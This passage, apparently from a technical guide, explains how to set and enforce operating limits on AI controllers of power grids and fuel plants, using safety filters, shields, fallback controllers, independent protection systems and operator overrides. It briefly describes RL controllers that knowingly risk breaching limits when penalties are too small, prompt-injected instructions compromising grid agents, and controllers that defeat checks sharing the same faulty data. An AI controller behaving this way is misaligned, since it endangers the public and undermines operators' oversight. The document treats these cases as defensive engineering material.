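Voltage needs both an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit mostly protects equipment, while the lower one prevents instability, voltage collapse and false relay operations, according to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard FAC-011-4* (2020). The upper limit is calculated the same way as the limit for line A. If generators disconnect at 435 kilovolts, losing the largest reactor adds 9 and the meters may be wrong by 2, the upper limit is 424. Spain's upper limit did not leave this kind of margin for some plants.

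NERC's current North American standard, *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon*, requires low-voltage limits to be at or above the settings of the relays that disconnect customers when voltage falls. This allows a limit to equal the relay setting, so a designer should add a margin between them.

Stability limits are the hardest to check because no meter shows them directly. Suppose two identical lines can transfer at most 3,000 megawatts between two regions before the machines at either end lose synchronism. Losing one line doubles the reactance between the regions and halves that maximum to 1,500. The machines also swing during the fault, so a simulation might show that they stay synchronised only if the flow was below 1,100 before the fault, even though the remaining line could carry more without overheating.

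Engineers run such simulations in advance and give the control room a simple number, which is valid only for the conditions they studied. NERC requires their method to account for demand, generation and equipment out of service, and does not let them count on the relays that automatically disconnect customers at low frequency or voltage. A controller should not be allowed to count on these relays either, because it could then use up spare capacity that the network needs before disconnecting customers as a last resort.

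### System operating limits and their deadlines

North American rules call all these limits system operating limits, or SOLs. An interconnection reliability operating limit, or IROL, is an SOL whose breach could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation of the network or cascading outages. Each IROL has a maximum time for correcting a breach, called Tv, of at most 30 minutes. Organisations called reliability coordinators oversee the system operators in a region and set its IROLs.

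| Breach | What the system operator must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual flow above the normal rating | Bring it back within the rating | The duration of the emergency rating that covers the flow |
| Predicted flow after a contingency above the highest emergency rating | Start its plan to correct it | No single deadline, but the coordinator must be told of a breach that lasts 30 minutes |
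| IROL | Return within the limit | Tv |

NERC's *Transmission Operations* sets the duty to start a plan and the deadline for IROLs, and also requires operators to assess the network at least once every 30 minutes. That minimum is too slow for a controller, because a change it made just after one assessment could go untested against possible contingencies for up to half an hour. A controller should run that test before each action.

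What counts as an interconnection reliability operating limit (IROL) depends partly on the reliability coordinator identifying it. For NERC's *ERO Enterprise Joint IROL Activity Report* (2024), a review team interviewed 16 of the 17 reliability coordinators. Together they had about 99 IROLs, but five had none and one had 44. Only some added a margin to the limit. The interviews took place in 2022, before the current standards took effect, but those standards still leave each coordinator to describe how it identifies an IROL.

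Part of the difference comes from words such as "widespread", which have no agreed threshold. A study can show that a cascade would stop after the loss of two pieces of equipment and 10 megawatts of demand, or after six pieces and 3,000 megawatts. The definition treats both cascades alike because each stays within an area that a study has predicted. The review team also found labels such as "SOL Plus" and "Serious SOL", and believes some coordinators may use them to avoid the extra rules that apply to IROLs. A controller should therefore receive the number, the deadline and the required response for every limit, whatever its label.

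One coordinator asked the team about a case in which Tv is 30 minutes and operators know that the steps they have taken will end the breach in 40. The coordinator wanted to know whether they should cut off customers in midwinter to save ten minutes. Software that has only the limit and the deadline would cut them off. Whoever writes the limit has to decide beforehand what should happen in such a case, including who may exceed the limit.

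### Limits on the controller itself

A controller can keep every flow and voltage within bounds and still do harm, for instance by wearing out a switch or acting on a faulty reading. It also needs limits on its own behaviour. The table gives invented limits for a controller that runs a 100-megawatt battery and two reactors.

| What the limit covers | Example | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
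| Devices | The battery and reactors 1 and 2, but no line breakers | Actions nobody has studied |
| Size of one action | 20 megawatts | A single large mistake |
| Rate of change | 10 megawatts a minute | Changes too fast for other equipment to follow |
| Number of actions | Four switchings per reactor per hour | Wear, and switching back and forth |
| Total effect across sites | 200 megawatts in any five minutes | Many sites making the same move |
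| Valid inputs | Voltage between 360 and 440 kilovolts, less than ten seconds old | Faulty or stale data |
| Intermediate steps | Every step meets the network's limits | A safe result reached by an unsafe route |

The limit on total effect is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose 400 sites run the same software, and each may change its output by two megawatts a minute. Together they could change output by 800 megawatts in a minute. The total in the table allows them a combined average of only 40 megawatts a minute, or 0.1 each. Fixed shares still work when communications fail, but they go unused at sites that don't need to change their output. A central allocation wastes less, though each site must drop to its fixed share when it loses contact.

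The total reserve promised also needs to be tracked. Zhang and colleagues warn that software agents negotiating at several levels could promise the same battery twice, leaving less reserve available than was promised. They propose a ledger that ties each promise to one physical quantity.

A narrower range of valid inputs rejects more faulty readings, but also more real ones. A reading of zero on a live line is probably wrong, but a voltage 10 per cent above normal may be real, as it was during the last seconds before the Spanish blackout. The range in the table would have stopped the controller at that point. Stopping it is acceptable if the fallback control can handle extreme voltage, but dangerous if the fallback is to leave everything as it is.

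Limits on intermediate steps matter because a controller can pass through an unsafe state on the way to a safe one. In the earlier example, the controller could open the overloaded line C before or after shifting generation. Both orders end in the same state, which passes the N-1 test, but opening C first leaves the network in breach of N-1 until the shift is complete. Zhang and colleagues count reaching a safe final state through an unsafe one among the failures they expect from AI agents. They would authorise the path as well as the final state.

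Dai and colleagues likewise argue that limits on a physical system must hold along the whole path. They add that an instruction in a language model's prompt is not an enforceable limit, and that a penalty during training does not guarantee compliance. A controller may still breach a limit when the expected gain exceeds the penalty.

### Pressure, temperature and gas

The same subtraction works at a fuel site, and sometimes it shows that no safe setting exists. In the sealed hydrogen room from earlier, a leak adds 0.05 percentage points a second and the gas becomes flammable at 4 per cent. If an automatic system closes the valve when the detector reaches a set value, and the detector and valve take ten seconds each, the concentration rises by one percentage point before the valve closes. Gas left in the pipe adds half a point and the detector may be wrong by another half, so the set value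 should be 2 per cent.

That assumes the gas mixes evenly. If the richest pocket holds twice the average concentration, it becomes flammable when the average is only 2 per cent. The same deductions then leave a setting of zero, so the room needs better equipment. If the new detector is accurate to 0.25 points, the detector and valve together take five seconds, and a shorter pipe adds 0.1 points, the deductions come to 0.6 points and the setting can be 1.4 per cent.

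Pressure limits have to allow for temperature because the pressure of gas in a closed tank rises as the gas warms. Suppose a tank's relief valve opens at 30 bar and its automatic shutdown acts at 28 bar, both measured as absolute pressure. A controller fills the tank to 26 bar on a night when the gas is at 15 degrees Celsius. By the afternoon the gas has reached 35 degrees, and the pressure has risen to 26 × 308 / 288, or 27.8 bar, with no gas added. A sensor error of 0.5 bar could then cause a shutdown. To stay below 27.5 bar on a hot afternoon, the controller should stop filling at 25.7 bar.

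Temperature limits should apply to the hottest point rather than the average, because one failing cell in a battery with thousands hardly changes the average. The limits often need to include a minimum temperature too, since charging lithium-ion cells below freezing can damage them.

The limits must also be set so that the controller stops first, then an alarm sounds, then the plant's own safety system shuts it down, and the relief valve opens last. If the controller's limit is above the shutdown value, the safety system will routinely trip where the controller should have stopped, until somebody decides that it trips too often.

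### Limits that change with conditions

A fixed limit has to suit the worst day of the year, so it wastes capacity on most other days. In Australia, where rooftop solar is common, some network companies use dynamic operating envelopes instead. An envelope sets how much power a customer's equipment may export in each period, based on the expected state of the local network. SA Power Networks, the distribution company in South Australia, tried this and then offered it more widely. Customers could choose a fixed export limit of 1.5 kilowatts or a flexible one of up to 10 kilowatts. The company's decision to extend the scheme suggests that it found the idea workable, but does not show how often voltage went outside its limits.

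To calculate an envelope, the network company forecasts demand and solar output, then finds the largest total export that keeps voltages and currents within bounds. A street with two houses shows how this works. Each can export up to 5 kilowatts at 230 volts, and their exports may raise the voltage by no more than 10 volts. Both use a stretch of cable with a resistance of 0.2 ohms, and the far house uses another 0.3 ohms. By the formula for voltage drop, leaving out reactive power:

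(0.2 × near export + 0.5 × far export) / 230 ≤ 10

| Method | Near house | Far house | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 5.0 kW | 2.6 kW | 7.6 kW |
| Equal limits | 3.3 kW | 3.3 kW | 6.6 kW |

Maximising the street's total gives the far house about half as much as its neighbour, purely because of its location. Setting equal limits reduces the total by about one kilowatt, or 14 per cent. Customers at the end of a street have an obvious objection to maximising the total, as do new customers in a scheme where older ones keep generous fixed limits. The objection to equal limits is that they waste clean power.

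*Fair Dynamic Operating Envelopes using Distributed Multi-Period Optimal Power Flow* (2026) proposes a compromise. It starts from the largest total, scales it down by a chosen factor, and shares out the reduced total so that the largest fraction of energy any customer loses is as small as possible. But no customer may receive more than under the first method. On the two-house street, a factor of 0.8 leaves 6.1 kilowatts to share. The gap narrows only because the near house drops to 3.5 kilowatts, while the far house still gets 2.6. The voltage rise also falls to 8.7 volts, which leaves some room for error.

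In *Risk Assessment of Fair Multi-Period Dynamic Operating Envelopes under Uncertainty*, Quessongo, Gebbran and colleagues (2026) build on that method and measure the voltage risk that remains. They stress that envelopes are not meant to prevent every voltage breach, since envelopes that did would be far too cautious. They fix the envelopes, simulate up to 1,000 days with forecast errors, and record how often voltage leaves its limits, by how much, and whether it stays out for at least three hours. A network company could then set a ceiling on each figure.

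The test network is a standard model with 33 connection points, 15 solar units, eight wind units and eight batteries, so the results may not apply to an Australian suburb. Quessongo and colleagues tried five reduction factors from 0.60 to 0.80 and selected the largest as the best. None of the five failed, so the search does not show where the risk becomes too high.

In the earlier simulations they rely on, two of the six situations tested needed emergency cuts in demand. Both were peaks in demand, one at night and the other with little renewable output. An export limit does little to help with either. How fair the cuts appeared also depended on the measure used. When demand peaked and renewable output was low, customers lost a total of only 0.07 megawatt-hours. The result was perfectly fair by one common index, because almost all customers kept almost all their supply, but very unfair by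 another, because the small loss fell on a few. A company should choose its measure and explain it to customers before it knows which of them will lose supply.

The quick calculation behind the envelopes leaves out electrical losses. Its voltages differed from those of a full calculation by up to 0.8 per cent, which on the two-house street would be nearly 2 of the 10 volts. The margin should cover this error as well as errors in the forecast. Each envelope also needs an expiry time and a lower limit to fall back on if no new envelope arrives, because a high limit that was safe yesterday may be unsafe today.

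### How limits go wrong

A limit set too close to a trip value leaves no time to respond. If a controller may raise voltage to 434 kilovolts and generators disconnect at 435, ordinary meter error can cause a disconnection. Setting the limit below the trip value by the meter error plus the voltage rise expected from a contingency prevents this, provided someone has checked the generators' actual trip settings.

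Two correct limits can also conflict. When operators have different values for the same SOL, NERC requires them to use the more restrictive one. This works for two maximums, but not when a minimum is higher than a maximum. For example, an electrolyser like the one at Gangneung needs about 100 kilowatts to run safely. If the local network could supply only 80, the only way to satisfy both limits would be to switch the electrolyser off, and the controller's rules should cover that case in advance.

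Other conflicts need an order of priority. Under NERC's rules, a generating company must obey a system operator's instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. A controller should apply the same order of priority to requests from the network and report any request it refuses.

A limit also does not work if the check uses the same faulty reading as the controller. If the meter on line A reads 10 per cent low, it shows 594 MVA when the true flow is 660, and neither the controller nor the check detects that the flow is over the 600 MVA limit. The pressure regulators in the Merrimack Valley failed in a similar way. The written limit should specify a separate source for the check, such as the meter at the other end of the line, and how far the two readings may differ before the controller has to stop.

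Gradual loosening is harder to notice. Suppose operators find that the 600 MVA limit on line A is costing money and raise it by 2 per cent. Nothing goes wrong, so they raise it again. After four increases the limit is about 649 MVA and the margin is gone. The fifth takes it to 662 MVA, and the line would now overload if B tripped. Operators could run the line for years without discovering this, because the margin matters only when B trips.

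Limits can also become outdated without anyone changing them. NERC found that some coordinators had no process for reviewing their IROLs, while others reviewed them periodically or when the network changed. For each limit, a designer should record the harmful value, the contingency and every part of the margin as separate entries, with the date and the name of the person responsible. Anyone who wants to raise the limit then has to say which entry was wrong. A temporary increase should expire automatically, so that keeping it requires a new decision.

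## Enforcing limits when the controller is wrong

A written limit restrains a controller only if something outside the controller can block commands that would violate the limit. The simplest safeguard is to restrict the controller's permissions. If its account can operate only one battery and two reactors, a command to open a line breaker has no effect. Limits on flows and voltages need more than permissions, because a command that is harmless at noon may be dangerous at six in the evening.

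### Penalties and prompts

Developers often train controllers by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and learns to choose those that earn a higher score. They can subtract a penalty from the score whenever an action breaks a limit, but the controller can still score higher by risking a breach if the expected savings exceed the expected penalty. Suppose a risky setting saves $100 each time and has a one in 1,000 chance of overloading a line, with a penalty of $50,000. The expected penalty is only $50, so a well-trained controller chooses the risky setting. If it does so every five minutes, it overloads a line about every three and a half days on average.

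A penalty of $200,000 raises the expected cost to $200 and should end the behaviour, but only if overloads are as likely in the simulator as on the real network. If the overload happens only once in 5,000 attempts in training, the expected penalty is $40 and the controller still takes the risk.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the effect in a toy world where a software agent has to avoid tiles of lava. Without a safeguard, the agent learned to earn a reasonable score but kept breaking its safety limit throughout training. Agents that could not choose the riskiest moves broke the limit only a few times and reached a high score early.

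A prompt is even weaker, because it makes some of a language model's outputs more likely than others but does not block any of them from reaching a circuit breaker. *TwinGridShield* (2026) notes that a grid agent's input also mixes trusted instructions with untrusted content, and that instructions hidden in such content have already compromised other applications.

### The nearest permitted action

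A safety filter uses a model of the network to judge each proposal. If it has to correct one, the usual rule is to change it as little as possible:

minimise (action − proposal)², subject to every operating limit

Suppose a controller proposes to export 50 megawatts from battery 1 and 30 from battery 2. Half of battery 1's output and all of battery 2's flow through a line with 40 megawatts of room:

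0.5 × battery 1 + battery 2 ≤ 40

The proposal would add 55 megawatts, which is 15 too many. The filter cuts battery 1 to 44 megawatts and battery 2 to 18. It cuts battery 2 by twice as much because each megawatt cut there relieves the line twice as much.

The nearest permitted action is not always the best one. Cutting battery 2 alone by 15 megawatts would have been enough, but the filter removed 18 megawatts of output. The correction also leaves the line exactly at its limit, so the limit has to be set with a margin for errors.

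Switching is harder to correct because a breaker must be either open or closed. A filter can instead count the devices whose positions would differ from those proposed. By that measure, doing nothing is only one change away from opening the overloaded line C, but it would let C overheat.

### Letting the margin shrink slowly

A filter that checks only whether the next state is within the limit may let a controller go straight to the edge. A barrier condition prevents this by restricting how much of the remaining margin, h, each step may use:

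h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If the limit is 420 kilovolts and the voltage is 416, the margin h is 4. With γ set to 0.25, the next margin must be at least 3, so the voltage may not exceed 417. One step later it may reach 417.75, and after ten steps about 419.8, but it never reaches 420. If the voltage is already too high, the same condition forces it down. At 422 kilovolts h is −2, so the next value may not exceed 421.5.

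A small γ also makes the filter more tolerant of errors in its network model. Suppose that in the model each extra Mvar of reactive power raises the voltage by 0.04 kilovolts, but a line is out of service and the true figure is 0.06. At 416 kilovolts the filter allows 25 Mvar, which should raise the voltage by 1 kilovolt but raises it by 1.5. The filter then allows less at the next step, because the measured margin is smaller. With γ at 0.25, the controller's own actions cannot push the voltage past the limit unless their true effect is more than four times the modelled one. With γ at 1, the filter would have allowed 100 Mvar in the first step, taking the voltage to 422 kilovolts.

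A low γ slows the controller because it also blocks large moves that would have been safe. The condition restrains only the controller, so if losing a reactor raises the voltage by 9 kilovolts, the limit itself has to include a margin for that rise.

### Handing over to simpler control

A switching design takes control away from the learned controller altogether, whereas a filter corrects individual commands. A monitor tracks measurements from the electricity network and switches to a fallback controller when one passes a threshold. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) describes a version in which plain feedback control takes over past the threshold, and any controller may run below it if its commands stay within a set size. The designer then mainly has to trust the monitor and the fallback, which are usually much simpler to test than a neural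 network.

The threshold for switching to the fallback must be far enough below the voltage limit to leave time for the handover. Suppose the voltage can rise by 0.2 kilovolts a second, the monitor takes two seconds to react and the fallback takes another six to stop the rise. The voltage can rise by 1.6 kilovolts in that time. Adding 0.4 kilovolts for meter error gives a margin of 2 kilovolts, so the threshold for a 420-kilovolt limit is 418 kilovolts. The learned controller should get control back only after the voltage has stayed below, say, 415 kilovolts for ten minutes. Otherwise, control could keep switching between it and the fallback.

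A fallback that corrects frequency with a battery cannot work if the learned controller has already emptied that battery. The monitor should therefore also hand over control when the charge falls to the amount the fallback needs.

Some reasons to switch away from an AI controller are unrelated to voltage or frequency. CISA and its partners advise owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when an AI system's outputs no longer meet safety or performance requirements. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 21448, a road vehicle safety standard that emphasises defining the conditions a system is designed for, detecting when the system has left them and then triggering a fallback. For a grid controller, one such condition might be that no more lines are out of service at once than were ever out together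 in its training data.

### Malik's shield

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a shield in Grid2Op, a simulator for research competitions in running a power network. A neural network proposes an action. The shield simulates one step ahead and rejects the action if any line would exceed its thermal limit. In the full two-layer design, the neural network chooses only from a short menu, and a separate layer carries out the choice and applies the shield.

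Malik trained the controllers on a small network, then tested them there with a forced line outage. Malik also tested them, without retraining, on a larger network, but reports no forced outage there. Each run lasted up to 200 steps and ended early if the network collapsed. The loading figure is the highest loading on any line during a run, averaged over the runs.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Rejected actions per run |
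|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, line outage | Single layer, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| | Single layer with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| | Two layers with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Large network | Single layer, no shield | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| | Shield only | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| | Two layers, no shield | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| | Two layers with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

In the clearest result, the shield tripled the survival of a poor controller after an outage. But peak loading still averaged 114 per cent, so the shield did not keep every line within its limit. This contradicts Malik's description of safety as a property that the shield enforces regardless of how good the controller is. Probably the outage itself overloaded a line and no available action could relieve it in time.

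The two-layer controller did far better on the small network, but the shield rejected only one of its actions every four runs, so most of the improvement probably came from the controller's design. An outage test of the two-layer controller without a shield would have settled the question, but Malik does not report one.

Every controller survived on the large network, including the one with no safeguards, so survival there is not evidence that the shield works. Adding the shield to the two-layer controller reduced peak loading from 98 to 87 per cent, but the simplest controller reached 88 per cent without a shield. The "shield only" row is hard to interpret because the paper describes that variant as a trained controller in one place and as random actions in another.

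Other details conflict. In the main text, the shield replaces a rejected action with the nearest safe one, while in the appendix it replaces it with no action. The large network has 118 connection points in one passage and 59 lines in another, too few to connect them all. The text also contains a note to replace its figures. These are reasons to treat the numbers as preliminary.

The shield also had an unusually good model because it made its predictions with the same simulator that served as the test network. Malik acknowledges that real deployment would need a fast, reliable substitute for the simulator. The tests included no control-room operators, and the shield did not check whether the network could survive a further contingency.

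A system operator can still use the count of rejected actions to decide when to switch to the fallback. After the outage, the shield rejected about one in seven of the single-layer controller's actions. A controller that is wrong that often should lose control to the fallback, even if the shield catches every mistake.

### Filters for voltage and frequency

Malik's shield checked line loading, which changes over minutes. Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, built a filter for voltage and frequency, which can change within seconds. The filter uses a more elaborate barrier condition and adjusts generators' target settings. They simulated two standard test networks, with four and ten generators, and required voltage to stay between 95 and 105 per cent of normal and frequency to stay within half a hertz of normal. The voltage percentages below are derived from the margins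 they report.

| Generators | Disturbance and limit tested | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 5% more load, voltage | Within the limit | Within the limit, with more margin |
| Four | Generator trips, frequency | Breach | Smaller breach |
| Four | 5% more load, both | Voltage breach | Within both limits |
| Ten | Generator trips, frequency | Within the limit | Within the limit; filter not needed |
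| Ten | 15% more load, voltage | Falls to about 84% | Falls to about 92% |
| Ten | 20% more load, voltage | Collapse after 2.6 seconds | Falls to about 91%, no collapse |

In one of six cases, the filter kept the network within a limit it would otherwise have broken. In three others, the network still broke the limit because the generators could not respond strongly enough. Preventing a collapse is still a large benefit, but a designer should describe it as reducing harm rather than enforcing a limit.

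The filter had to recalculate every 20 milliseconds. Its average calculation was fast enough, but one in the hardest case took 87 milliseconds. The longest calculations came while voltage was changing in the most complex way, which is a bad time for a late correction. Preparing the filter for a network with 140 connection points did not finish in a practical time, and a national network has far more connection points.

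Albustami and colleagues also proved mathematically that some cases were safe, but only mild ones, such as a 2 per cent rise in load with a small forecast error. David Dalrymple, who leads a British government programme that seeks such proofs for AI, argues in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025) that tests can cover only a tiny fraction of possible situations. He adds that a proof holds only while the real network matches the mathematical model, so operators have to keep checking that it does.

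Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, put a small filter in each of several inverters. Each filter uses only local measurements of frequency and its rate of change. They simulated a sudden load increase of 525 megawatts on the ten-generator network, with inverters replacing some generators, and tried to keep frequency within 0.07 hertz of normal. The filters kept frequency within that band with both five and seven inverters, whereas it fell below the band at several inverters without them.

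When Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese limited the extra power the inverters could supply, two inverters reached that limit and the frequency at one of them fell outside the band. A filter in an inverter therefore needs spare power to draw on, as a conventional reserve does.

All three studies are simulations. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) notes that system operators in the United States, Britain and Australia are considering such safeguards for connecting small generators. It also finds little research on how the filters would fit into existing power systems and markets, or on whether they might stop a generator from supporting frequency when the network needs it.

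### Language models with a power-flow check

A power-flow solver calculates the voltages and flows that result from a given pattern of generation and demand. Language models are poor at this without a solver. In *VeraGrid-Agent*, Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi (2026) gave several models 150 multiple-choice questions about local networks. The models answered 42.7 to 49.3 per cent correctly alone, and 97.3 to 100 per cent when they could run a solver. The remaining errors came from misinterpretation by the models, not from the solver. Answering questions is much easier than controlling a network, but the difference in scores is large enough to rule out relying on a language model to calculate power flows itself.

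Some agents also propose actions. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), the software uses a solver to check that a command is valid and that the simulation can still find a solution, then applies the action to a simulated copy of the network. A second agent checks whether the action fixed the original breach without causing another, and the software undoes the action if it made matters worse. Undoing an action works well in a simulation, but on a real network, closing a breaker again cannot undo an outage that has already put a hospital on its emergency generator for an hour, so the check has to come before the action.

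A language model can also request the wrong calculation, which the solver then completes correctly. *GridMind* (2025) describes software that checks that a solver has balanced power to within a very small error before the language model interprets the result. This check catches a failed calculation, but not one run for the wrong substation. The similarly named *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent that can run up to five tools in a row to study a new connection. If such an agent chose the right tool 97 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would choose all five correctly only 86 per cent of the time.

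The choice of solver also affects which problems a check can catch. According to *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), TwinGridShield checks actions with a DC model of the network. Such a model usually assumes that every voltage is at its normal value and leaves out reactive power. It can catch an overloaded line quickly, but it would have missed the rising voltage in Spain.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* also points out that earlier tests of such agents had not corrupted the evidence that both an agent and its checker use. Suppose a faulty signal shows line B in service when it is open. The agent proposes to open line C, and the solver approves because it relies on the same faulty signal. All the power then shifts to line A. An independent check would compare the signal with the current measured on line B, which would be zero.

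*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) recommends that trusted tools produce all the numbers and that these numbers pass a check before they reach a control-room operator. If no person is involved, the check has to be between the agent and the equipment. The agent must have no other way to send a command and no permission to change the check's model or limits.

### When the filter fails

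Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese designed their filters with a simplified network model and tested them in a detailed one. Neither model showed a breach when the filters responded within about 0.012 seconds. With slower filters, breaches appeared sooner and were larger in the detailed model. A designer who had tested only the simplified model would have accepted a filter that was too slow.

Measurement errors can also cause a filter to make errors. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) warns that calculating the rate of change of frequency directly from successive readings can amplify noise. If two readings taken 10 milliseconds apart are each wrong by 0.001 hertz in opposite directions, they produce a false change of 0.2 hertz per second. That is faster than the frequency falls when the illustrative network loses a one-gigawatt station. Averaging over a longer period reduces the noise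 but delays the response.

A filter can test its model by comparing each prediction with the result. If an action should have raised the voltage by 1 kilovolt but raised it by 1.5, a line may be out of service or a meter may be faulty. Several such errors in a row are a good reason to hand control to the fallback.

A filter that looks only one step ahead causes a different kind of failure. Suppose a line carries 600 megawatts and its limit is 650. Demand will add 20 megawatts a minute to the flow for five minutes, while power stations can reduce it by only 10 a minute. If they start at once, the flow ends at exactly 650. But a filter that looks one minute ahead allows the controller to do nothing for the first two minutes, because the flow rises only to 620 and then 640. After that, even if the stations reduce the flow as fast as they can, it reaches 650 and then 660.

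*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points out that a system can be within its limits and yet have no way to stay there. To avoid this, a predictive safety filter plans several steps ahead. It permits an action only if some later sequence of actions keeps the network within its limits and ends in a state that the fallback can hold. In the example, it would have rejected the first decision to do nothing. The filter needs a demand forecast, so an error in the forecast can make it fail.

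Sometimes no permitted action exists, as in at least half of Albustami and colleagues' cases. Their filter then applies a compromise that keeps the breach small, which is sensible when the limits are of similar importance. It is dangerous if the filter can allow a gas concentration above the flammable limit to avoid a small overload on a line. The designer should mark the limits that the filter may never relax, rank the others and have the filter alert the control room whenever it relaxes one.

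Several controllers can also break a limit together even when each one's filter works. Suppose two controllers share a line with 20 megawatts of room, and both propose to add 15. Each filter checks only its own controller's proposal and approves it, so the line ends up 10 megawatts over its limit. Each controller then cuts 10, which leaves 10 megawatts of room. Each adds 10 to fill it, so the line is 10 over again, and the cycle could repeat indefinitely.

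Fixed shares or a central allocation would prevent this, as with the limit on total effect across sites. The controllers could also take turns, or send their proposals to one filter that adds them up.

### Protection that shares nothing with the controller

All these mechanisms use software and measurements that can be wrong, so the last layer should not depend on the controller or its filter. On an electricity network, that layer is the protection system, which should have its own sensors and power supply. It protects equipment rather than the network, and many trips together can cause a blackout, as they did in Spain and Portugal, so the layers above it should make trips rare.

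A fuel plant has a safety instrumented system, made up of sensors, a simple logic unit and valves or switches that bring the plant to a safe state. The international standard IEC 61511 covers these systems in the process industries, including non-nuclear power stations. It calls for enough separation between the safety system and the ordinary control system that a fault in the control system cannot stop the safety system from working. The two systems may share a device only if an analysis shows that the risk is low enough.

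Sensors are the easiest part to share by mistake. If the controller and the shutdown system use the same sensor, a single faulty reading could make both respond wrongly, much as the pressure in one abandoned main did with both regulators in the Merrimack Valley. Shared software is just as risky, since one faulty update could disable both systems. A separate gauge and a logic unit of a different design cost more, but they remove the most obvious ways for both systems to fail together.

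Separation also determines which system can override the other. Dalrymple gives the example of a rule that stops an AI system from shutting down a power plant when demand is high, which could also block a necessary emergency shutdown. This conflict cannot arise if the filter can check only the controller's commands and has no connection to the shutdown valves.

An attack in 2017 showed that separate hardware is not enough to protect a safety system. Attackers broke into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and used malicious software, later named Triton, to try to reprogram its safety controllers. No AI was involved. According to FireEye, a security company that investigated the attack, some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, leading the owner to discover the intrusion. With more care, the attackers might have left the plant running with a safety system that would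 not respond.

The attackers succeeded as far as they did because they could reach the safety system's engineering computer through a network. The safety system had its own hardware, but anyone with access to that computer could alter it. The controllers also had a physical key switch that restricts reprogramming, but according to the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, it was set to allow changes.

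An autonomous controller should have no account on the safety system and no network route to it. If the controller needs a valve's position, the safety system can send it over a one-way link. CISA and its partners recommend a similar arrangement, in which the plant's network pushes data out to AI systems without giving them lasting access. The safety system's key switch should stay in the locked position except during approved work, and an alarm should sound in the control room whenever someone turns it.

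## Building an override that works in time

Protection and safety systems respond to a few measurements that engineers chose in advance. A control-room operator may know about something those measurements don't cover, such as a wildfire or a broken meter, and needs a way to act on it before the controller does harm. A single emergency stop button is often a poor way to do this, because stopping the controller can be worse than letting it carry on.

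### Five ways to intervene

Suppose a battery near a town relieves a line rated at 300 megawatts. The line carries 350 megawatts minus the battery's output. With the battery supplying 60 megawatts, the line carries 290, but its meter has frozen at 250. To save charge, the controller starts cutting the battery's output to 10 megawatts, which would bring the line to exactly 300 if the meter were right. The safety filter uses the same meter, so it allows the cut. By the time a control-room operator is ready to intervene, the battery is down to 30 megawatts and the line carries 320.

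The operator has five options:

| Act | What the equipment does next | When it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Veto one action | Stays as it is, while the controller keeps working | The cause remains, so the controller will propose the action again |
| Freeze the controller | Holds its last settings, while protection and simple regulators keep working | Demand, pressure or battery charge is changing, so the settings will soon be wrong |
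| Change the controller's limits | Follows the controller within the new limits | The controller's measurements or model are wrong |
| Take manual control | Follows only the person's commands | It needs faster or more frequent adjustment than a person can manage |
| Shut the plant down | Stops, and isolates any fuel | Other equipment depends on it |

A veto would stop the cut in the battery's output, but the stuck meter would still show 250 megawatts and the controller would soon propose another cut. Freezing the controller would hold the battery at 30 megawatts and leave the line overloaded, and shutting the battery down would raise the flow on the line to 350 megawatts. Requiring at least 60 megawatts from the battery would bring the flow back to 290 megawatts, but the controller would still rely on the stuck meter and miss any later rise in demand. Manual control is the best choice here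 because the operator can raise the battery's output and watch a different meter.

The designer also has to specify what a freeze holds constant. For example, a controller might be filling a hydrogen tank, with the pressure at 26 bar and rising by 0.1 bar a minute. Freezing the valve's position lets gas keep flowing, so the tank reaches its shutdown pressure of 28 bar in 20 minutes. If the freeze instead holds the target pressure at 26 bar, a simple regulator closes the valve.

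### A stop that does not depend on the controller

CISA and its partners advise owners to have a way back to traditional automation or manual operation for every process that AI runs. In the failsafe section of their guidance, they say an AI system should be able to fail without disrupting critical operations. They want owners to add ways of bypassing or replacing it to their existing safety and incident procedures. They also suggest that contracts specify when AI features can be switched off, and that the operator control the switch. The aims are sensible, but the failsafe section gives no response times and does not explain how to transfer control, so the designer has to work out both.

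A stop button that sends a message to the controller's own computer may do nothing if that computer has crashed. The override should instead run from the operator's desk to a simple selector switch near the equipment, which accepts commands from either the controller or a person, but never both at once. This requires equipment that someone can operate remotely, which the gas company in the Merrimack Valley did not have.

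The two command paths should share as little as possible. If both use one communication link that works 99.9 per cent of the time, the operator loses the override for almost nine hours a year, possibly during the storm that makes it necessary. A second link of the same quality would cut this to about half a minute a year, but only if the links fail independently, which two cables in the same trench do not.

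The stop should stay in force until someone deliberately releases it. Software often restarts itself after a fault, and a restarted controller may have no record of the stop. The selector switch itself should therefore hold the stop, even through a power cut. It should also discard any commands that arrive during the stop, or they could all take effect when someone releases it. The operator's screen should show the stop as active only after the switch has confirmed it.

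### Transfer without a jump

When the fallback control takes over, its first command should match what the equipment is already doing. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. A common type of regulator calculates its output like this:

output = K × error + stored correction

The error is the difference between the measured value and the target. K sets how strongly the regulator responds, and the stored correction builds up while an error persists.

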